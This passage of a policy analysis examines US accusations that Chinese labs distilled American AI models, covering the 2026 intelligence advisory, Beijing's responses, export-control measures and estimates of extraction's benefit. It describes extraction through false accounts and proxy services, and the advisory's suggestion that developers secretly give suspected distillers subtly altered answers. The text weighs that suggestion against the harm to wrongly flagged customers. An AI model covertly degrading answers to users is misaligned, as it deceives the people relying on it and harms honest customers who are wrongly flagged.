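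The entry for GPT-oss-20b is still a clue to where the agencies got their information. When Moonshot runs the model on its own hardware, OpenAI receives no traffic and has nothing to report. The agencies must have learned of this use some other way, perhaps from a company that hosts the model for others, a technical paper, or material from inside Moonshot. Internal material would also explain the duplicate entry for Google's image model, since engineers often use nicknames in their files. The agencies may have copied the name of every American model in Moonshot's records, including those used only for comparison or to filter data.

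Another detail suggests a source besides the American developers. The agencies write that Chinese companies have frameworks that check the quality of the answers they collect, to detect whether a developer has tampered with them. These checks run on the distiller's computers, where Anthropic or OpenAI could not see them. The NSA could have learned of them from intercepted messages, which would make the advisory the first real evidence from outside the complaining companies. Interception would also explain why the agencies did not publish their proof.

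But some of the advisory clearly draws on Anthropic's disclosures. MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours appeared in Anthropic's February post, as did the prompts, described by The Next Web, that ask a model to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it has already given. SecureWorld says the agencies refer to industry disclosures for the networks of tens of thousands of false accounts. On these points, the agencies add no observations of their own. Readers cannot distinguish them from the points based on intelligence, because the agencies do not identify either kind. The only footnote in DeepSeek's profile refers to DeepSeek's own report on V3.

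The lists of models could be wrong even if the agencies read Moonshot's files correctly. Some of the Chinese proxy services known as transfer stations cheat their customers by charging for a leading model and passing the request to a cheaper one, according to Risky Business, a cybersecurity publication. A laboratory that buys their logs may therefore have a folder labelled "Claude Opus" that contains another model's text. The folder would be good evidence that the laboratory wanted Claude Opus outputs, but weaker evidence that it obtained them.

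### "Core" and "awareness"

The agencies' strongest claim is that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. As with Anthropic's totals, scale is evidence of effort, not of how much the models improved. The agencies also write that distillation shortens development and reduces its cost "significantly", but they give no figures. The claim about strategy is hard to reconcile with the White House's admission in April that distilled models do not match the originals. It may be true of some of the six companies and false of others, since the profiles range from DeepSeek's 12 models to a couple of sentences on Alibaba.

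The agencies are more careful about the Chinese state, saying that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a much weaker charge than direction or support. In US intelligence assessments, "likely" conventionally means a probability of about 55 to 80 percent. SecureWorld points out that the agencies present awareness as an inference and offer no direct evidence of state coordination. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* went further and described the practice as "tacitly encouraged" by leaders in Beijing.

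Chinese officials were almost certainly aware by September 2026, since Anthropic had published its accusations in February and MOFCOM had answered the one about Moonshot in July. It would matter much more if they had known in late 2024, or had told the companies to carry on. The phrase establishes neither, but a reader in Congress could use it to connect the six companies to the Chinese state.

### The advice to alter answers

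The agencies recommend that American developers look for suspicious use, such as a new account that immediately reaches its maximum or a subscription that produces far more traffic than one person could. They also recommend that developers share what they find with other developers, cloud companies and resellers, and "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers.

A developer could follow the last suggestion by giving suspects less detailed reasoning, a different but correct route to the answer, or a different style. The agencies advise against telling suspects about the change. A distiller whose account is closed opens another within hours, but one that does not notice the change keeps paying for worse data. Developers should still tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about changes that affect them, according to SecureWorld.

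Developers will wrongly suspect some customers. The Next Web objects that a government is advising companies to give customers worse answers without proof that those customers did anything wrong. Even a good detector could flag many innocent customers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 of a developer's million heaviest accounts belong to distillers, and that its detector catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. It would flag 9,000 distillers and 19,800 honest customers, so more than two thirds of the people receiving altered answers would have done nothing wrong.

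Some alterations would do customers little harm, such as a change of style or a correct solution by a different method. Less detailed reasoning is worse, because a programmer or a doctor may rely on the missing step. SecureWorld adds that any heavy user may wonder whether their answers are affected, now that the agencies have published the advice.

The agencies' findings weaken the case for secrecy. If Chinese companies already test answers for signs of tampering, they are the customers most likely to notice it, while a small American company that pays for one account does not run such tests. A developer could reduce the damage by altering only the style of its answers until it has linked an account to a distiller, and by giving flagged customers a way to prove who they are. Letting customers prove their identity would give up some secrecy, but it would allow honest customers to complain.

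Sharing information would probably do more good, since a network that spreads its accounts over four developers is easier to detect if all four combine what they see. The agencies call for sharing but, as SecureWorld notes, do not say who should organise it or what legal protection participants would have. A cybersecurity advisory cannot provide the antitrust guidance that Anthropic requested in June.

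### How the companies and Beijing replied

None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment on the advisory. Xia's joke in July remains the most specific reply to Kratsios from anyone at Moonshot, and it came from an employee's account rather than the company. Moonshot could have replied in more detail by publishing when it finished pre-training K3 or by saying whether any of its staff had used Fable.

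*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Chinese ministry's statement of 27 July the first direct official response to the accusation about Moonshot. The spokesperson said that the charges had no factual or legal basis and that American companies also distil Chinese models. The statement cited nearly 200 US start-ups that had urged Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models. CSET observes that the ministry denies that Chinese companies distilled American models while also arguing that everybody distils.

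Those two arguments can be consistent, because an official can deny a particular charge and add that the conduct would be normal anyway. The second argument is weaker than it sounds. American companies do train on Chinese models' outputs, and Nvidia, for example, has released training data generated partly with R1. But DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows this, while Anthropic's terms forbid it. The US agencies acknowledge that distillation is a legitimate technique and object to doing it without permission. To show a double standard, the ministry would need to cite an American company that had distilled a Chinese model against its owner's terms, and it cited none.

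China replied to the September advisory within a day or so. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry's Mao Ning attributed that development to "high-level technological self-reliance" and told the United States to stop making unfounded accusations. Stan (2026) noted in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that Mao did not address any of the charges against individual companies or dispute the account of how they had routed their requests.

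A spokesperson could easily have challenged the dates in DeepSeek's profile by pointing out that GPT-5 did not exist when DeepSeek trained the original R1. Perhaps nobody checked the dates, or perhaps Chinese officials wanted to avoid questions about the entries that were right.

MOFCOM responded at greater length on 9 September. Xinhua's English report, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), omits some of the ministry's sharpest points, which appear in the Chinese report, *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026). There, the ministry accuses the US government of tying the interests of individual companies and investors to national security and of using security agencies to interfere in ordinary business. It also calls the regional restrictions in some American companies' terms unfair and suspects the US government of endorsing them.

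China's objection has some merit, because the agencies treat a breach of a company's terms of use as a matter for the NSA, even though companies write those terms partly for commercial reasons. But the conduct also included the use of false identities, and a government may reasonably worry about who gains access to strong models. China has also blocked ChatGPT itself, so it is in a poor position to complain about geographical restrictions.

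The ministry's warnings became more specific over the summer. In July it promised "all necessary measures" against any action that substantially harmed China's interests. In September it said China would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies under the pretext of fighting distillation. It did not specify the countermeasures, which could have ranged from a formal protest to restrictions on American companies in China.

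It also offered to discuss AI in the dialogue that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to hold. Like the April memo, the advisory came out shortly before a meeting between the two leaders. The day it was published, Bessent told an audience in Dallas, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." He may have meant to sound confident before the talks, but the agencies were warning that distillation threatened American technological leadership. Both claims can be true if the danger is that Chinese models stay close behind American ones and are much cheaper.

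ABC News had expected AI governance to come up at the September talks. Afterwards the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and the Chinese account stressed human control over AI. Both governments can agree on these matters without admitting fault. If they discussed extraction, they left it out of the commitments they announced. The incident channel would be of limited use for dealing with extraction, since China maintains that nothing improper happened.

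## The trade blacklist and the rule on overseas computing

In June 2026 Anthropic asked two senators for tighter chip controls and for penalties on companies that distil its models. By early December the Commerce Department had restricted the computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad and had put an Alibaba subsidiary on the Entity List, its export blacklist. Commerce justified both measures by the need to keep advanced chips from Chinese users, a concern older than the complaints about extraction, so the timing alone does not show that the complaints led to either measure.

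### The listing that the administration held back

DeepSeek came closest to being listed before most of the complaints were made. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) recounts a Reuters report from June that an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List in 2025. The Trump administration then held off on listing them to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Reuters relied on two people familiar with the matter, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). The government has not published the decision or the committee's reasons.

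Extraction may not have been among those reasons. A senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations, which alone would be enough for a listing. The committee cannot have relied on OpenAI's memo to Congress or Anthropic's public accusations, because both date from February 2026. It could have known of OpenAI's earlier private warnings, or of the House report of April 2025 that drew on OpenAI's testimony. But extraction is very unlikely to have been the reason shared by the whole group, since CXMT, for example, makes memory chips and has no obvious use for a chatbot's outputs.

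The episode also shows a weakness in the House's model theft bill, which would make the listing committee vote on distillers. Officials had apparently already voted to list DeepSeek, but the company still did not go on the list.

The table gives the position of the five best-known accused companies in early December 2026.

| Company | Position on the Entity List | Ground that officials have given |
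|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Approved in 2025 but held back; not among the November 2026 additions | Support for China's military and intelligence services |
| Moonshot | No listing announced | None |
| MiniMax | No listing announced | None |
| Alibaba | Parent company not listed; its Singapore subsidiary Apex added in November 2026 | Risk of chip diversion |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | On the list since January 2025 | Help with China's military modernisation |

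Z.ai's case suggests that a listing does little to stop extraction. The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse it of distilling American models by mid-2026, about a year and a half after the Commerce Department listed it. The list restricts what other companies may supply to Z.ai, but a reseller that hides its customers can still sell Z.ai's staff access to Claude. A listing may still slow a laboratory by making chips and other equipment harder to get.

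### Why Commerce listed an Alibaba subsidiary

On 24 November Commerce announced that it was listing Apex Enterprise Solutions, the Alibaba subsidiary, and six companies tied to Megaspeed International. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that supplies Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes Commerce's stated reason, a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users. Commerce did not claim that any chips had been diverted. Suppliers now need a licence to send the seven companies anything covered by US export rules, and officials will review applications with a presumption of denial.

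Alibaba replied that Apex had "never diverted" restricted chips and that it would fight the listing (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*).

The blacklisting does not appear to be a response to Anthropic's June letter about Alibaba. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that the investigation began in 2024, after officials noticed signs that Megaspeed might be routing Nvidia chips to China. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and the next month Nvidia stopped selling to the company, all before Anthropic accused Alibaba of anything. Alibaba's connection to the case also concerns hardware. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, one of the seven blacklisted companies, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in the Malaysian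 state of Johor, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

### What the November rule restricts

Before November 2026, US rules treated owning a chip and renting one very differently. A supplier needed a licence to ship advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to that company's data centre in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters of this in guidance issued in May. But if a Malaysian operator bought the same chips and rented them to the Chinese company, the rental needed no licence. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this gap to the bureau's 2009 advisory opinion on cloud computing.

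The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It closes much of the gap by controlling chips according to who will use them. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Russia. The requirement also applies if the companies are based elsewhere but their ultimate parent is based in one of those places. The rule covers advanced data-centre chips, the computers built around them and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory.

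Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold therefore corresponds to

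$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{989 \times 16} \approx 758 \text{ H100 chips}$$

Suppose a Malaysian operator orders 1,000 H100s and plans to rent 800 of them to Moonshot. A supplier who knows of the plan needs a licence before shipping. If the operator first rents the chips to a Japanese bank and later switches to Moonshot, the operator itself needs a licence for the change. Operators that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

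DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, about 2.7 times the threshold. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100 but has slower connections between chips. DeepSeek then trained R1 from V3's base version on 512 H800s, about two thirds of the threshold. Training on extracted answers takes even less computing power. If Alibaba's exchanges came to 58 billion tokens, as guessed earlier, 758 chips could process them once in about 14 hours at the speed DeepSeek reported for V3. The rule can still limit Chinese developers, because their newest models are much larger and use much more reinforcement learning.

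The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share work and data as a unified whole. A laboratory that rented 700 H100s from each of three unconnected operators might therefore stay under the limit, much as distillers spread their prompts over many accounts. This would be less efficient, because chips in separate buildings are hard to use for a single large training run.

Commerce also exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products. This exemption will be awkward to enforce because the chips that rank products for Alibaba's shoppers can also train its Qwen models, and an operator would have to look at what its customer was running to tell the two uses apart.

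Separately, the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where Commerce sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

One part of the November rule formally loosened export controls. It removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration created in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced. The removed provisions included an export classification for AI model weights, so Commerce gave up a general control on exporting models while American developers were warning that China was copying their models' capabilities.

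### Whether extraction led to the rule

The best argument that the companies influenced the rule is that it resembles what Anthropic had requested five months earlier. BIS also disclosed that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed Commerce to issue it. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that in July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over extraction and said officials were "finding watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. In August, Tom's Hardware reported that the controls were already in preparation (*New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*).

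The government's own explanation does not link the rule to distillation, although the sequence fits. The bureau never mentions distillation in the rule's summary or its explanation of the new controls, and neither does the press release. The rule's nearest phrase is "algorithmic theft", which it lists with cyber-espionage and disinformation among the hostile activities that advanced models could support. In context, this seems to mean theft committed with the help of an AI model, not the copying of one. John Moolenaar, who has condemned extraction more often than almost anyone in Congress, also did not mention distillation when he welcomed the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He praised the rule for keeping chips out of the wrong hands.

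Members of Congress were trying to close the rental gap long before Anthropic complained. Representative Michael Lawler introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025, and the House passed it a month before Anthropic's first post about extraction. In the spring of 2026, Moolenaar's committee, the one most receptive to the companies' complaints, endorsed the bill as a way to stop Chinese firms using American chips through the cloud. The committee treated model extraction as a separate problem and recommended that Congress ask Commerce to "treat model extraction as industrial espionage", as quoted in The Edge Singapore.

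A scandal at Nvidia probably explains the rule's timing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the week before the rule appeared, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had run Megaspeed. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the affair. The scandal is a weaker explanation for why officials wrote the rule, since they had reportedly been working on it since at least August.

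Commerce had also relaxed its chip rules after a year of complaints from OpenAI. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales of certain chips to China. This timing suggests that reports of extraction were not driving chip policy. The November rule would make sense even if nobody had distilled Claude, though the later disclosures may well have made officials more willing to tighten the rules again.

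### The joint House report

On 20 November, the day after the rule took effect, two House committees published a report on Chinese AI models. Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, had opened the investigation in April. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) cited concern about unauthorised distillation as part of the background. But the investigation was mainly about how American companies came to build Chinese open-weight models into their products, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026).

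The committees found that "much of the PRC's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models". This closely resembles Anthropic's claim in February, although the word "apparent" makes it a little more cautious. The committees added that American firms were helping to supply data that trains Chinese models, which would mean that some of the useful material did not come through false accounts.

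The committees drew on more varied sources than the 2025 House report on DeepSeek did. The House Committee on Homeland Security writes in the foreword that they obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They also received classified briefings, held closed meetings with federal agencies and academics, and consulted "frontier AI developers". The three companies can explain why they chose a Chinese model and how they use it, but they are poorly placed to know what its developer trained it on. For evidence of extraction, the committees therefore had to depend mainly on the American developers, the September advisory by the NSA, CISA and the FBI, and whatever the classified briefings contained. The report has a classified annex, so its public part may understate the evidence.

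The committees address extraction in two groups of recommendations, "Share Threat Information and Strengthen Defenses", which runs about five pages, and "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction", which runs about one. Giving more space to the first is sensible because developers can act on a shared indicator even when nobody knows which laboratory is responsible, while imposing a penalty requires a named culprit and evidence that would hold up if challenged. The remaining recommendations concern American open-weight models, tracking which models companies use, and working with allies.

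### From Anthropic's logs to a proposed penalty

The joint report lets readers trace one company's complaint to a proposed penalty. The table starts with Anthropic's post of February 2026 and rates the evidence for each link.

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's post to the September advisory | The agencies refer to industry disclosures about false accounts, and repeat Anthropic's detail that MiniMax moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours | Use of company disclosures documented; Anthropic's post as the source of the MiniMax detail inferred |
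| The advisory to the joint House report | The chairmen name the advisory among the research they drew on | Documented |
| The report's finding to its proposed penalties | The report has both a finding on extraction and a set of recommendations on imposing costs for it | Documented |
| The proposed penalties to a restriction in force | Commerce listed Apex four days later, but over chip diversion | No evidence of a link |

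The accusation grew stronger over time. Anthropic accused three companies in February. In September the agencies accused six and called the Chinese government "likely" aware. In November the chairmen wrote that "Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap", which treats the government as responsible rather than just aware. The advisory does not contain the evidence needed to support that claim.

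The House report also makes the source of one claim harder to see. The chairmen write that "federal investigations" found that Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts, but the agencies had cited industry disclosures for the scale of those networks. A member of Congress who reads only the House report will reasonably believe that the government discovered all this independently, when part of it came from the companies that want the penalties. The committees also spoke to developers directly, so they may have heard the same observation from both Anthropic and the agencies and counted it twice. They could have avoided these problems by stating whether each claim about extraction came from a company's logs or the government's own collection.

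### Why diplomacy can outweigh the evidence

A listing committee can decide whether DeepSeek meets the legal test, but the President has to deal with China's response. The United States and China agreed a trade truce in the autumn of 2025, after China had threatened to restrict exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The Commerce Department then suspended a rule that extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. On 9 November 2026, a week before Trump left for Asia, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. Officials could have done so without changing their view on whether Chinese companies use subsidiaries to get round the list.

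The same calculation makes listing DeepSeek unattractive even to an official who believes everything OpenAI has said about it. As a Chinese company, DeepSeek already cannot freely buy the best American chips, so listing it would add fairly little. The harm could be large and would come quickly if China carried out the countermeasures it threatened in September. An approved but unpublished listing is also useful in negotiations, because the administration can offer to keep holding it back. Hu Qimu, a Chinese professor quoted by Global Times, called the reported delay "a positive signal" for relations.

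Fedasiuk argued in August that the US government already had the legal powers it needed, and should use them against laboratories that commit fraud on an industrial scale, not against distillation itself. If that is right, the main obstacle is the administration's reluctance to use those powers, and neither more evidence from Anthropic nor a new law from Congress would remove it.

Diplomacy did not stop every measure, however. The administration issued the computing rule on the day Trump left for a trip that was to include his third meeting with Xi that year (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). It listed Apex about a week later. Both measures were probably easier to take because they formally fall on companies outside China. The seven listed companies are in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and most of those who must apply for licences under the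 rule are data centre operators and chip suppliers. Officials will review applications case by case, so they can still approve some as a concession to Beijing. The Nvidia scandal had also made it politically damaging at home to do nothing about chips. No comparable scandal was forcing the administration to act on extraction, which may be why DeepSeek stayed off the list. Its absence is therefore weak evidence that officials doubt the accusations against it.

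## How much extraction has helped Chinese developers

In arguing for chip controls, Anthropic assumes that extracted answers account for a good part of China's progress in AI. The NSA, CISA and the FBI went further and called distillation the core of six companies' strategy. Nobody outside those companies has measured the effect, but outsiders can estimate how much text the companies collected and check what effect similar amounts had in published experiments.

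### How much text the companies collected

Anthropic counts exchanges, while developers measure training data in tokens, so converting between them requires guessing how long Claude's answers were. The table uses a low guess of 2,000 tokens per exchange and a high range of 10,000 to 25,000. The high range comes from Nathan Lambert, who helped build the American open model Olmo 3. He gave it in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects), a response to Anthropic's February post. The counts for March to July 2026 come from Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026*.

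| Company | Traffic counted | Tokens at 2,000 per exchange | Tokens at 10,000–25,000 per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed in February 2026 | 0.3 billion | 1.5–3.8 billion |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | 24 billion | 121–303 billion |
| Moonshot | Disclosed in February 2026 | 6.8 billion | 34–85 billion |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | 46 billion | 230–575 billion |
| MiniMax | Disclosed in February 2026 | 26 billion | 130–325 billion |
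| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | 302 billion | 1.5–3.8 trillion |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 6.8 billion | 34–85 billion |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 0.8 billion | 4–10 billion |

The low guess is probably closer for programming agents. The distiller mainly wants the new text Claude writes, but an agent works in many short steps and its software resends the whole conversation to Claude at each step. Counting all the text in every exchange would therefore count much of it dozens of times. Answers in public training sets vary just as widely in length. Tülu 3, a general set, has about 500 tokens per prompt, and OpenThoughts 3, a reasoning set, has about 8,300, according to figures in RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*.

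Even the low estimates include a lot of text that added no new training material. Anthropic says Z.ai sent Claude more than 3 million exchanges in ten days of June, mostly to clean up answers it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek were also relaying their own customers' requests. But Anthropic can only count what it detects on its own models, and the US agencies say the companies also used models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The true amounts could easily be several times larger or smaller.

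The extracted datasets are small compared with a pre-training set. At 2,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax's collection equals about 0.2 percent of the 14.8 trillion tokens used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3, and Alibaba's about 2 percent. On Lambert's highest assumption, only Alibaba's would reach as much as a quarter of that total.

The same collections look large next to the datasets that developers use after pre-training. Lambert puts Olmo 3's fine-tuning set at 20 billion tokens. MiniMax collected more than that even on the low guess, and Alibaba collected about 15 times as much. The exception is DeepSeek's February total of 0.3 billion tokens, which is smaller than the Tülu 3 dataset.

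### What a small set can teach

A base model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training. Fine-tuning on good answers mostly teaches it how to use that knowledge, for instance by breaking a problem into parts, checking its work or calling a tool at the right moment. A few thousand examples can be enough, as they were in the first stage of R1's training.

The examples also make reinforcement learning possible where it would otherwise stall. With the method DeepSeek used for R1, a model learns nothing from a question if all 16 of its answers are wrong, because they all get the same reward. If the model has a chance *p* of getting any one answer right, the chance that at least one of the 16 is right is

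$$1-(1-p)^{16}$$

In a hypothetical example, a model solves a certain kind of programming task once in a thousand attempts. If it tries each task 16 times, only 1.6 percent of the tasks will produce a correct answer to learn from. If imitating a stronger model's solutions raises its success rate to 5 percent, that share rises to 56 percent. The model still fails most attempts, but its developer can now improve it by training it on its own correct answers, without the stronger model.

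*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compares small models trained on the same mathematics questions by imitating a stronger model's answers, by reinforcement learning, or by imitation followed by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone gave better accuracy than imitation alone in almost every case, and the combination was more accurate than either alone. Imitation did more to widen the range of problems that a model could solve at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then made the model solve them more reliably.

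Because compute was limited, the combined runs used models with at most 3 billion parameters. The gains may differ in size for a model as large as Z.ai's planned GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion. However, DeepSeek's published recipe for R1 follows the same order of steps.

A mid-sized model can gain much more from imitating a strong teacher model than from reinforcement learning alone. In the R1 paper, DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone brought a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to 47 percent on AIME 2024, a high school mathematics competition. Training the same model instead to imitate about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 brought it to 72.6 percent. R1 was about twenty times larger than the Qwen model, however. A laboratory training its own flagship has no teacher so much stronger than its own model and should expect a smaller gain.

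Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation gave a "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and agentic tasks with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. This claim is consistent with the academic results. The policy argument depends on the size of the gain, but Anthropic published no figures, so "significant" could mean two points on a benchmark or twenty.

### Estimates by outside researchers

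Lambert's analyses are the most detailed by someone who builds such models. In his Interconnects article, he called the effect of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges on its next model negligible and guessed that they came from a small team's experiment. He thought the much larger collections of MiniMax and Moonshot could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but he would not call extraction a crucial factor in what the Chinese laboratories can do.

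He gave two main reasons. Most of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into generating the student's own attempts, and another model's text can't replace them. Adding a teacher's answers is also hard, because researchers have often found that a particular teacher unexpectedly makes the student worse.

After Kimi K3 came out, he went further, arguing in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that extraction matters less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance. He expected extraction to help most when a laboratory enters a new field, such as the research-level physics in the CritPt benchmark, where American models are far ahead. He thought Fable 5 probably had no impact on K3 because of the timing, although the 19 days of access made a small one possible.

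Lambert also reports that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that developers of open models have struggled to use the newest ones in their recipes. Sequoia Capital gives the example of Thinking Machines, an American company that pre-trained its model Inkling independently, then used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, to start the fine-tuning. If Kimi is good enough for that, a Chinese laboratory that loses access to Claude can legally use other Chinese models. If Kimi learned from Claude, some of Claude's skill may still reach the laboratory that way.

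Lambert's estimates have weaknesses. He has no access to the Chinese companies' data, and he has an interest in relaxed rules because his own team relied heavily on text generated by other models. He also dismissed the use of American models in reinforcement learning partly because there were few samples. That was true of DeepSeek in February, but Anthropic later counted about 80 times as many exchanges from DeepSeek in two weeks of July. Anthropic also reported that Alibaba had used Claude to build training environments and that Z.ai had used it to write tasks and judge answers. A laboratory can reuse a good training environment millions of times on its own chips, so counting tokens would understate the environment's value.

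In October 2026, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, published *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. The paper sets Anthropic's counts from February and June beside the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score. SCSP read approximate values from a chart and put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. In a later comparison, Fable 5 scored 163 and K3 scored 158.

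SCSP itself warns that "convergence does not establish causation". The dates fit poorly with the view that extraction drives Chinese progress. The earliest campaign in the agencies' advisory began in late 2024, near the end of the period in which the gap closed. The gap then grew during 2025, when the agencies say several of the companies were extracting. But the index doesn't refute that view, because earlier extraction may have gone unreported and American developers may have sped up for unrelated reasons.

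The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, reads the same index as evidence of copying. Its paper *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* notes that the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones since early 2025. It argues that a cycle of extraction and release explains such a steady lag better than independent innovation would, and that without extraction America's lead might be far larger than seven months.

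Epoch AI also puts the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. If Chinese laboratories depended on extraction, their lag would probably be fairly steady, but many other things could produce a steady lag. For example, a follower can read published research, see which approaches worked and avoid the failures. Separating these explanations would require knowing whether companies that don't extract lag further behind, and the institute's argument does not establish that.

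Sunny Cheung, who studied Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 that describe distilling leading models, calls the technique essential to the rise of Chinese AI (Cheung, 2026, *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*). The papers are good evidence that Chinese researchers use distillation widely and especially want reasoning traces, but wide use does not show that any one foreign teacher model is essential. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that ending extraction would be a temporary setback, worst for independent laboratories, because the large technology companies have plenty of their own data and a Chinese data industry would meet the remaining demand.

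### The reported delay at Z.ai

In the autumn of 2026, American developers' safeguards against distillation reportedly began to slow Chinese laboratories. Reuters reported on 26 November, in an article carried by The Business Times, that Z.ai had missed its planned release of GLM-5.5 that month. One source attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards. A person familiar with Moonshot said that safeguards had also slowed the company's work, and that it had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*).

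Z.ai's missed release date for GLM-5.5 is fairly well established, because two people described the plan to Reuters and the model had not appeared. The claim that a shortage of training data partly caused the delay comes from one unnamed person, who may have seen the shortage directly or heard it given as an explanation in a meeting. Ordinary development problems may also have contributed. GLM-5.5 has about four times as many parameters as GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released that week, and an increase that large often causes delays by itself.

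The explanation is embarrassing for Z.ai because being slowed by safeguards against distillation suggests that the company was trying to distil, so its management is less likely to have invented it as an excuse. But Reuters wrote that the new details "show" how OpenAI's and Anthropic's efforts have slowed Chinese AI development, and one source at each company is weak evidence for that.

If the source is right, the delay also gives a rough idea of how much extraction helped. Z.ai had hoped to finish by the end of the year, so the delay was a month or two, not counting any effect of new chip rules, and safeguards caused only part of it. That would mean extracted answers were useful but not indispensable. However, Z.ai probably still had some access to American models, and it had already learned from the answers it collected earlier in the year. A laboratory that had never had such access or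 answers might be much further behind.

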